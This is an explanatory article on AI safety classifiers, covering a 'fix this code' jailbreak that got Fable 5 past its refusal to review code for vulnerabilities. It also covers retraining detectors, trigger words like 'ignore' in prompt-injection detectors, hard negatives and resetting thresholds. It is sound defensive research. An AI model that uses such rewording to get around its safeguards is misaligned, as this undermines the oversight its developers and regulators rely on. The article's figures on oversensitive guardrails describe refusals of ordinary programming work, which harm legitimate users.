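Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside account of the bypass. Moussouris wrote it after Anthropic privately sent her the research paper, which she believed no other outside expert had read. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. When they asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

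On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero, because less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A gain of zero would make the bypass CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. If the gain were 1, discoverability would raise the total, because "fix this code" is about as easy to find as a jailbreak can be. The need for several manual steps would keep the weaponization score down.

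The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gain was zero, and the published evidence leaves some doubt. Known and planted vulnerabilities are a weak test of what the technique could make the model do. Anthropic most wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and a test using flaws those models also find can't show whether "fix this code" gets around that block. A better test would use code with difficult, unpublished flaws and count those that only Fable 5 found. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes all concern the vulnerabilities in the report.

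This uncertainty is the best security argument for retraining. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that officials, besides worrying about the paper, suspected a China-linked group had already used the method. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

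David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Sacks's account, the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down and got no details of the threat. Nobody can retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes, and a quick rule against "fix this code" would have blocked one of programmers' most ordinary requests. Once the order was in force, a new classifier was the obvious way to restore access to the model. It was probably not enough, since Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic also promised to cooperate with the government on protocols and to report malicious activity, and that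 the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

The case against retraining is that the behaviour was useful and largely harmless. Moussouris argued that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the letter also described Fable 5's guardrails as oversensitive even before the retraining. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

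She was partly right about the fix. Anthropic blocked the specific technique almost every time, so in that narrow sense it was fixable, but the retrained safeguards also flagged more routine coding and debugging, as she had predicted. Attackers could get the same help from other models, so the extra blocks did little to slow them. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the retraining and found both extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5, but it also suggests there was no large weakness to fix.

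The retraining looks hard to justify as a response to the bypass alone. Anthropic could have saved the examples for a later update and tested the technique on harder flaws in the meantime, which would have spared programmers the extra false positives. But Anthropic was also responding to a government order, and the alternative was probably a longer shutdown. That would have been worse for programmers than having their requests fall back to Opus 4.8 somewhat more often, because they couldn't have used Fable 5 at all.

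This argument supports retraining only while the government insists on the block. By September, Fable 5.1 allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which the Amazon researchers had asked for before they tried "fix this code".

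## Retraining on new attacks while limiting false positives

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores match the labels on its examples. The classifier can match them using any feature that separates the attacks from the benign examples, even one unrelated to harm. Suppose all the examples of a new attack use Base64, a way of encoding data as plain text, and none of the benign examples do. The classifier can then classify every example correctly by flagging Base64, but it will also flag a programmer who pastes in an encoded image.

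### Why new attack data causes false positives

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe this kind of shortcut formally. They write φ(x) for a surface feature of a prompt, such as a word, its topic or its position, and z for the label. The mutual information I(φ(x); z) measures how much the feature reveals about the label. In their account, the shortcut appears when

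I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent; z)

If the labels are correct, no feature can predict them better than intent does, because intent determines them completely. But a classifier can still come to rely on a feature that predicts them nearly as well and is easier to learn.

The experiments mostly concern language models that developers fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, but separate classifiers learn from the same kind of data. In one test, each prompt contained two harmless exam questions. The original Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After fine-tuning with a defence called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second, probably because attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, after legitimate text. In another test, inserting a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a random technical term of similar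 length had no such effect.

Shortcuts like these persist through training when the data contains too few hard negatives, which are benign examples that closely resemble an attack. Ordinary traffic contains very few of them. In the invented service, the retrained classifier wrongly flags about 1,500 more benign requests a day. If the operator had added 10,000 random benign requests to the training data, only about 15 would have been of this kind. They would have little effect alongside 2,000 variants of the new attack, because a classifier that flagged everything resembling the attack would be right on more than 99% of those 2,015 examples.

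The labels can also be too broad. This was probably true of Fable 5's launch classifier, since Anthropic wanted it to block nearly all biology. Training on more examples with the same labels would only have made the classifier more consistent.

Some harmful requests can't be told apart from legitimate ones without more context. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Similarly, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A poisoner and a pharmacologist could ask the same question in the same words, and a classifier that scores only those words must give both the same score.

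This limits what retraining can do. If the 30 new attacks in the invented service were indistinguishable from the 1,500 benign requests, the operator could only flag all of them, none of them or a random share. Better training data helps only if the texts differ in some way the classifier can learn. Otherwise the operator needs other information, such as the model's reply, the rest of the conversation or the user's identity.

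### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

The best-measured false positives are flags on harmless text that contains words common in prompt injections, such as "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences, so every flag on it is a false positive. They compared how often words appear in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then used a language model and three human reviewers to narrow the candidates to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences around these words, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

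ProtectAI's detector, the best open one at the time, flagged 43% of the NotInject sentences but only 14% of ordinary benign prompts, so the trigger words clearly increased its false positives. Three other open detectors flagged at least 94% of the sentences and about two-thirds or more of the ordinary benign prompts, so their false positives went well beyond trigger words. Llama Guard 3 flagged less than 1% of the sentences but caught only 28% of attacks, which shows that a good NotInject score means little without a detection rate.

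Li and Liu also tested the effect of adding attack data to their own detector's training set. Attackers can hide injections in many kinds of file, but the training set had few examples in formats such as CSV. Li and Liu generated 435 more examples across 17 formats, less than 1% of the final training set. The retrained detector caught 76% of attacks in their test sets, up from 70%. False positives fell from 21% to 19% on ordinary benign prompts but rose from 25% to 36% on NotInject, or from 84 sentences to 121. An operator that measured false positives only on ordinary prompts would have missed that increase.

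Li and Liu first looked for words the detector had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was one of these false associations. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 hard negatives, which are benign examples containing combinations of those tokens, and Li and Liu added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell to 13%, and detection rose slightly, to 77%. A standard method for suppressing such shortcuts produced almost the same false-positive rate, but detection fell to 66%.

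The improvement on real traffic is probably smaller, because the same language model wrote both the repair examples and the NotInject sentences from very similar instructions. The test therefore measures how well the detector handles text that closely resembles its new training data.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured false positives on two sets of benign prompts about security and related subjects. One set had 600 prompts written for the purpose, and the other had 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions. Their best detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts, but 48% of the purpose-written set and 31% of the public one.

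They then added hard negatives in the style of the purpose-written prompts to the training data. This nearly eliminated false flags on the purpose-written set, but most of the false flags on the public prompts remained. Adding more of these hard negatives didn't close the gap. They did not test hard negatives that matched the public prompts, so it's unclear whether those would have worked.

Both sets deliberately overrepresent difficult cases, so 31% is not an estimate of the false-positive rate on live traffic. Bad labels are also unlikely to explain the figure. When two annotators relabelled 200 of the prompts without seeing the original labels, they disagreed about whether a prompt was benign only once. Results from a simple keyword detector also suggest that vocabulary is a large part of the problem. The detector caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of the two benign sets combined,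 since people discussing attacks use words like "jailbreak" more than attackers do.

Operators should take hard negatives from real traffic wherever possible. The requests that users complained about after the last update are a good source. Synthetic examples can fill gaps, but testing on examples from the same generator will make the update look better than it is.

Newer classifiers do better on trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test of several safety classifiers on NotInject. Its new classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the sentences. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none of the first group and 4 of the second. These are general safety classifiers rather than injection detectors, so some may do well here for the same reason as Llama Guard 3.

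### Forgetting older attacks

Retraining can also make a classifier worse at detecting attacks it used to catch. If the operator continues training the deployed version on new examples alone, training doesn't penalise mistakes on old ones, so learning the new attack can overwrite what the classifier learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

An overall detection rate can hide the loss of attacks that the classifier used to catch. The invented service's old version catches 160 of the 170 daily attacks that don't use the new technique. Suppose the retrained version caught all 30 of the new attacks but only 140 of the others. Its detection rate would rise from 80% to 85%, even though it would miss at least 20 attacks a day that the old version catches. The same can happen with benign requests, so a false positive that the operator fixed may return after a later retraining.

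The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples in with the new ones. A more thorough version is to retrain from the base model on all the data, which takes more computation but avoids carrying over shortcuts the old detector learned. When Li and Liu fine-tuned the existing detector on their added benign examples, false flags on NotInject fell only from 36% to 32%, but retraining from scratch brought them down to 13%. Some training methods also penalise regressions directly.

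### How Sangfor builds its training data

The Chinese security company Sangfor combines most of these remedies in a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Since April 2026, SESG has been the main way Sangfor updates its commercial classifier, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

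A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the classifier is failing on something new. They describe the problem in writing and supply at least 30 examples. The problem may be a new jailbreak technique, which disguises familiar harmful requests, or a new category of harm that the classifier's training didn't cover. SESG then generates about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half benign, and in most rounds half in Chinese and half in English.

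For a new technique, it works out rules for rewriting requests in the new style and applies them to both harmful and benign requests from a pool of more than 100,000. One technique was to phrase requests in classical Chinese. Classical Chinese is then equally common among the harmful and benign examples, so the style alone can't predict the label. Between 20% and 30% of the benign examples must be hard negatives, which are safe requests that resemble harmful ones. The rest are ordinary safe requests in the new style.

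For a new category of harm, all the benign examples are hard negatives on the same subject. In the gambling category, a harmful example asks which staking system is best for a dice game, and a benign one asks how banks can detect illegal flows of money. If the benign half consisted of recipes and travel questions, the classifier could get every example right by flagging any mention of gambling.

Hard negatives are easy to mislabel because they share most of their wording with harmful requests. SESG therefore checks the labels against the staff's written description of the boundary between harmful and benign. For gambling, coaching someone to bet or cheat is harmful, while studying gambling for regulatory purposes or discouraging it is benign. SESG uses one set of instructions to find benign examples mislabelled as harmful, and another to find harmful ones disguised as neutral analysis.

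These boundaries reflect Sangfor's policies and the laws it works under. Its harm categories include "subversion of state power" and damage to the country's reputation, so some flags that Sangfor counts as correct would count as false positives under another company's rules.

### Rebalancing toward the classifier's own errors

Before training, SESG removes many of the examples that the classifier already handles well. The deployed classifier classifies each example eight times, with some randomness in its answers. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples. In the class that the classifier handles better, either harmful or benign, it also keeps up to half as many easy examples as hard ones, and in the other class it keeps up to a quarter as many.

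The gambling round shows why the easy examples matter. The original classifier missed most gambling requests, so the hard examples were mostly harmful (about 1,520 harmful and 560 benign, inferred from the published totals). Training on these alone could push the classifier towards flagging everything about gambling. Adding the easy examples brings the totals to about 1,900 harmful and 840 benign.

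Ming and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives on two of the threats:

| Training data | Gambling: detection rate | Gambling: false-positive rate | Role-play: detection rate | Role-play: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, before retraining | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 examples | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
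| Easy examples, with the two rates swapped | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| SESG's method | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original classifier let most gambling requests through but blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. Retraining with SESG's method greatly reduced false positives on both threats without reducing detection, which changing the threshold could not have done.

Training on hard examples alone lowered role-play detection from 97% to 89%. This looks like forgetting. The original classifier already caught nearly all harmful role-play, so few of those examples counted as hard, and the new version had fewer of them to train on.

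The paper reports that dropping easy examples lowers F1, a score that combines precision and the detection rate, by 8 to 9 points on both threats. The role-play figure is probably a mistake. The paper lists an F1 of 89.37 for the hard-only version, identical to its detection rate, but the two error rates and the size of the test set imply about 93.6. Dropping easy examples would then lower F1 on role-play by about 5 points, which still supports keeping them.

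SESG's method did about as well as using the whole batch. It wrongly flagged 6 of 399 benign gambling examples, compared with 8 for the whole batch, and 11 of 643 benign role-play examples, compared with 9. Its main advantage is needing only 2,740 and 2,235 of the 4,000 examples, which saves computation in every later round. The comparison with the swapped rates is more striking, but it comes from one published result per setting. Shire and Kim trained their best detector five times with different random seeds, and its false-positive rate on difficult benign prompts had a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points. Some of the gap between 8.0% and 1.5% could therefore be chance.

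None of these comparisons leaves out the hard negatives, so they don't show how much of the fall in false positives came from those examples. For an operator worried about false positives, the most important test would be training on the same attacks with only ordinary benign examples.

### Sangfor's results over six rounds

After each round, SESG trains a new classifier from the base model on all the data it has kept so far. A round takes about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, or about 24 hours if the new version needs an extra stage of reinforcement learning to meet Sangfor's deployment standard. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the security staff took over.

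The six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail show little sign of forgetting. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on a test set for each threat.

| Threat, in order of training | Original classifier | Version first trained on the threat | Version after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
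| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The largest later fall in any score is half a point. But the gains may not carry over to threats the classifier hasn't been trained on. In the fifth round, the reinforcement learning stage improved the scores on all five threats used in training so far, but the score on mathematical notation, which had not yet been used, fell from 73 to 69.

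The original classifier probably performed better on ordinary traffic than its test scores suggest. Ming and colleagues say they drew the test sets from harmful requests that it had let through and benign ones it had wrongly flagged. They can't have followed this rule strictly, or the original classifier would have scored close to zero, but any such selection favours its replacements.

Sangfor also tested each version on copies of three published attacks and reported F1 scores of 92 to 97 for the final one. These sets contain no benign examples, so precision is automatically 100% and F1 is higher than the detection rate. The F1 scores imply detection rates of about 89% for classical Chinese, 94% for role-play and 86% for mathematical notation. These are good results on attacks that Sangfor did not use for training, but the tests don't measure false positives.

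Over the six rounds, the classifier's scores changed little on six public tests of general safety screening. The largest gain was 3 points, and the only fall was 0.2 points. The test most relevant to false positives is XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look unsafe. The classifier's XSTest score rose from 79.7 to 82.7, so the updates don't seem to have made it generally overcautious. Seven of the nine other systems in the comparison still scored higher on XSTest.

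F1 is a poor measure of false positives when a test set has about as many attacks as benign requests. On a test with equal numbers of each, retraining would raise the F1 of the invented service's classifier from 0.89 to 0.97. On live traffic, where attacks are rare, the same update would lower F1 from 0.24 to 0.13.

Ming and colleagues' results are good evidence that an operator can quickly train a classifier to detect new threats without losing its ability to detect old ones. Their evidence on false positives is weaker because they give separate rates only for gambling and role-play, and none for Sangfor's ordinary traffic. Still, the large improvement on role-play is encouraging.

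### Training from written rules

Anthropic generates its training data from a written constitution whose rules can be specific. For example, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the chemical weapons treaty.

Written rules make overly broad labels easier to correct. When its policy changes, an operator with a large set of hand-labelled examples has to find and relabel every example affected. If the rules are written in a constitution, the operator can rewrite the relevant rule and generate new examples. Experts can also comment on the rules, which is much easier than reviewing thousands of individual labels.

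Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier over several weeks in the summer of 2026. It rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and generated new training data from the revised constitution. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% afterward, partly because Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin.

Sangfor's descriptions of each threat serve a similar purpose to a constitution, on a smaller scale. The main difference is that Sangfor writes a new boundary when something goes wrong, while a constitution covers a whole field in advance. A constitution can therefore settle cases nobody has complained about yet, but whoever writes it has to anticipate what people will ask.

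Examples generated from written rules can be unrealistic. A rule may describe "interpreting lab results" accurately, but the questions generated from it may be tidier than those of a worried patient who pastes in half a blood test. Shire and Kim's results suggest that a classifier could correctly allow the tidy questions and still wrongly flag the messy ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's classifiers might improve with data closer to production traffic or with synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary.

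### Changing the design of the classifier

Changes to the classifier's design can also reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, blocked most jailbreaks but added 23.7% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues compared that design with three successors. The table gives computing cost relative to the first design, serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming attempts and the share of production traffic refused.

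| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious holes per thousand attempts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier is the best evidence that design matters, because it roughly halved both error rates without special training. Cunningham and colleagues had the existing input classifier score the reply as well. The extra context probably helps with benign requests as well as attacks, because an alarming question often gets an obviously harmless answer. The comparison is imperfect because the two designs protected different Claude models.

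The cascade then reduced the compute required. A small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The system blocks a request only if both flag it, so their rates multiply. If the first stage passed on 98% of attacks and the second caught 97% of those, the system would catch about 95%. If the first passed on 10% of benign requests and the second flagged 2.5% of those, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.25%. The retrained classifier in the invented service has the same rates. The second stage can't catch an attack that the first one missed, so the operator has to set the first threshold low.

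The final system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations. Each training conversation has one label, but the probe must give a score after every token so that the system can stop a reply partway. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and benign in the other, pushing the probe's score for the opening towards a 50% chance of harm.

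Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each token's error a weight

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the tokens scored in the conversation, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The harmless opening gets a low score and so almost no weight, which means the probe isn't penalised for treating it as benign. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. The averaging stops a single odd token from triggering a block. With thresholds set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe missed the most attacks when they left out both the weighting and the averaging.

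For escalated conversations, the combined score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that scores low on one often scores high on the other.

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It refused slightly more traffic than the cascade, possibly because the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. If so, more of the extra refusals went to scientists than to other users.

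## Resetting the threshold after retraining

Retraining changes the scale of a classifier's scores. Training pushes the classifier to score attacks higher than benign requests, but doesn't keep each request's score the same as before. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the false-positive rate can therefore rise or fall.

Retraining can shift the scores even when the classifier is no better or worse at telling attacks from benign requests. A common cause is a change in the share of attacks in the training data. Many classifiers output something close to the log-odds that an input is an attack, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that it is an attack divided by the probability that it isn't. If attacks make up 70% of the training examples instead of half, every input's log-odds rise by about 0.85. The inputs stay in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUC don't change,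 but more benign requests score above the old threshold.

Scores can also fall after retraining. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that its owners often retrain, to rescore about 99,000 prompts that other researchers had first scored before September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, as one would expect if scores had fallen generally. These counts can't show whether the lost flags were false positives or correct.

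Developers who build on someone else's classifier may get no warning of such a change. OpenAI does warn users of its moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

### How much of the gain came from a better classifier

Suppose the scores in the invented service follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Write b for the average benign score, a for the average attack score, t for the threshold and Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The false-positive rate F and the detection rate D are then

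F = 1 − Φ(t − b)

D = 1 − Φ(t − a)

In the old version, benign requests score 0 on average and attacks about 3.93. With a threshold of 3.09, the classifier flags 0.10% of benign requests and 80% of attacks. Retraining raises the average benign score by 0.28 and the average attack score by about 0.80, so at the same threshold the classifier flags 0.25% of benign requests and 95% of attacks.

| Version and threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Benign requests flagged per day | Attacks caught per day |
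|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 3.09 | 0.10% | 80% | about 1,000 | 160 |
| Old, lowered to 2.81 | 0.25% | 87% | about 2,500 | 174 |
| Retrained, 3.09 | 0.25% | 95% | about 2,500 | 190 |
| Retrained, reset to 3.37 | 0.10% | 91% | about 1,000 | 183 |
| Retrained, reset to 3.89 | 0.015% | 80% | about 150 | 160 |

Resetting the threshold to 3.37 restores the old false-positive rate and leaves detection at about 91%. So 11 of the 15 percentage points of extra detection came from a better classifier, and the other 4 came from accepting more false positives.

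The split is different at the higher false-positive rate. The operator could have caught about 87% of attacks without retraining by lowering the old version's threshold to 2.81. By that comparison, accepting more false positives accounts for 7 points of the gain and the better classifier accounts for 8. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because either a better classifier or a lower threshold can catch an attack that the old version only just missed. The operator should use the comparison at the false-positive rate it intends to run.

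The split also changes the number of additional false flags per extra attack caught. Comparing the two versions at the old threshold gives about 50. But once the retrained classifier exists, the operator can catch 183 of the 190 attacks at the old false-positive rate by resetting the threshold. Leaving it at 3.09 catches only 7 more a day and wrongly flags about 1,500 more requests, or roughly 200 for each extra attack, which an operator willing to accept 50 might well refuse.

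AUC rises only from 0.997 to 0.999, even though the share of missed attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.10% falls from 20% to 9%.

Resetting the threshold can compensate for shifted scores, but if retraining weakens the separation between attacks and benign inputs, it lowers what any threshold can achieve. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes the same limit for object detection with laser sensors. If retraining had made the hypothetical classifier worse at telling the two groups apart, the operator could still have restored the 0.10% false positive rate, but with a detection rate below 80%.

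### Setting the new threshold

The operator can set the threshold from measured scores without assuming a bell-shaped distribution, which real scores rarely follow. It runs a set of benign requests through the retrained classifier, sorts the scores and places the threshold so that the share at or above it equals the target false positive rate. With 100,000 benign requests and a target of 0.10%, the threshold goes at the 100th highest score.

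The benign requests must not come from the training data. The classifier has learned to give its benign training examples low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new traffic. The mix of requests should also match real traffic. A set full of hard negatives would push the threshold too high, so the classifier would miss attacks in exchange for avoiding false positives that are rare in practice.

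Some classifiers give many inputs the same score, often the maximum, and no threshold can separate those inputs. If 0.3% of benign requests tie at the top score, the operator must either flag all of them or flag nothing.

Resetting the threshold takes more care when a system combines several classifiers. If the system adds two classifiers' scores, as Anthropic's does, retraining either one can change the scale of the combined score. In a cascade, if the retrained first stage sends different requests to the second, the false-positive rate of the whole system changes even though the second stage is the same.

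The operator also has to choose which rate to hold constant. Keeping the old false-positive rate is a sensible default, because users then see about as many wrongful blocks as before and the whole improvement goes into detection. The last row of the table shows the opposite choice, which keeps detection at 80% and cuts false flags from about 1,000 a day to 150. That would suit a service where attacks do little damage and users complain a lot. After a severe attack, the operator may prefer to leave the threshold low, at least for a while.

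A target for the detection rate is harder to meet than one for the false-positive rate because it requires labelled attacks that resemble future ones. It can still be the natural choice when missed cases matter most. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017) describes a service that scores Wikipedia edits for likely damage. An anti-vandalism tool could query the service for the threshold that catches at least 90% of damaging edits while leaving the fewest edits to review, instead of using a hard-coded one. In the announcement's examples, the old system returned a threshold of 0.148, which caught about 91% of damaging edits, and the new one returned 0.093, which caught about 90%. According to the new system's figures, a tool that had kept 0.148 would have caught 84%.

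After a reset, the operator has to remeasure detection, particularly on the attack that prompted the retraining. That attack got through because it resembled benign requests, so its examples may score just above the old threshold. In the invented service, raising the threshold to 3.37 makes the classifier miss about 7 more attacks a day. If all 7 came from the 30 that use the new technique, the classifier would catch only about 23 of those 30, and an earlier measurement of "over 99%" would no longer hold.

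### Updating the model beneath a classifier

The best measurements of a threshold failing after an update come from a study that updated the underlying language model rather than the classifier. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on a language model's activations, froze the probes and their thresholds, and then replaced the language model with an updated one. The probes' scores moved because the activations had changed.

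Their main results cover 18 test cells from 16 updates of public models, where a cell is one update tested on one set of prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts before the update. Afterwards, the false-positive rate had at least doubled in 10 cells, fallen by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in the other 7. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. In that cell the AUC fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other cell's AUC changed by more.

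The detection rate in the Mistral cell rose from about 40% to 79% after retraining, but the whole apparent gain came from extra false positives. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts again, detection fell to 35%, slightly below where it had started. An operator that looked only at detection before the reset would have wrongly concluded that the update had greatly improved the probe. In most of the other cells where they tried the reset, detection was close to or above its level before retraining.

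The cell where the false-positive rate fell, an update between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, is more worrying for security. The probe flagged about a twentieth as many benign prompts as before, but its detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%. Users would have noticed fewer wrongful blocks and had no reason to complain, while the probe missed most attacks.

The 10 in 18 figure is a poor estimate of the usual failure rate. In the first half of the study, most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, and Shire and Kim fed both versions plain text without the chat formatting that the instruction-tuned version expects. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of those 9 cells. In the second half, they chose the updates by a rule fixed in advance, started almost entirely from instruction-tuned models and used each model's own chat format. Only 3 of the 9 cells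 in that half crossed either limit. The second half is closer to what an operator does when moving to a new release, though all the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

The problem is worse for attack classifiers with low false-positive targets. When Shire and Kim set the thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, the rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells, compared with 5 when they set them for 5%. This follows from the shape of the bell curve, where a shift of 0.28 in the benign scores multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by about 1.7, a 0.10% rate by 2.5 and a 0.01% rate by almost 3.

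The spread of the scores matters as well as their average. If the invented service's benign scores kept an average of 0 but their standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.1, the false-positive rate at the old threshold would again be 0.25%. Shire and Kim looked at 22 cases where the false-positive rate had moved substantially. The average and the spread together explained the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of them, while the average alone did so in only 9. Subtracting the rise in the average from every new score is therefore often not enough to restore the old false-positive rate.

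The repair was to run 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the probe's threshold from the resulting scores. In the nine cells from the first half, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. It required no new labels and no retraining of the probe. Retraining would have helped little, since probes refitted to the updated models typically ranked prompts about as well as the frozen ones. The operator has to store the prompts themselves, because old scores alone are no use. Contaminated prompts can ruin the repair, so the operator also needs to control who can add to the stored set.

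Counting the stored benign prompts that score above the old threshold is also the best simple way to check whether it needs resetting. Across many layers of the models in the first half, this count identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and gave a false alarm in 11% of the other cases. Checking for a large fall in AUC identified 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

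The results apply most directly to systems that include a probe, like Anthropic's. Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system, and an operator may well retrain its probes for every new model. But the experiment shows that a team can invalidate a classifier's threshold without changing the classifier, perhaps without knowing that the classifier uses the model they are updating. For an ordinary retraining, the experiment is good evidence that a stable AUC is a poor guide to whether the threshold still works, but it can't show how far scores usually move when the classifier itself learns from new attacks.

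### A score scale that stays the same between releases

An operator may use one classifier's score for several purposes, such as blocking requests at a high score and sending them for human review at a lower one. Other teams and customers may also have set their own thresholds. They would all then have to reset their thresholds after every retraining. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, developed at Cisco's AI security business.

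His method converts raw scores into calibrated ones, where 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. For each release, the operator scores a set of benign inputs with the new classifier, finds the raw score that gives each of these rates, and interpolates between them. The resulting conversion table ships with the classifier. In the invented service, the raw threshold would move from 3.09 to 3.37, but everyone who blocks at a calibrated score of 0.5 could keep that setting.

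More familiar forms of calibration turn a score into the probability that an input is an attack. That probability depends on how common attacks are, whereas the false-positive rate depends only on benign traffic. The operator seldom knows the frequency of attacks well, and it can change within days. Benign traffic is plentiful and, in Berlin's view, comparatively stable.

He tested the method on detecting fraud in credit card transactions. He fitted the conversion on about 60,000 legitimate transactions and checked it on about 139,000 others.

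| Target false-positive rate | Measured on new transactions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% |
| 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The last figure is based on only 13 flagged transactions, so the true rate could be from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test also used a single fraud detector and one split of the data. It shows that the conversion works on new data from the same source. Berlin did not test whether the calibrated thresholds still held after the detector was retrained, although that is the purpose of the method. There is no obvious reason for it to fail, since each release gets its own conversion, but a test on successive versions of an attack classifier would be more convincing.

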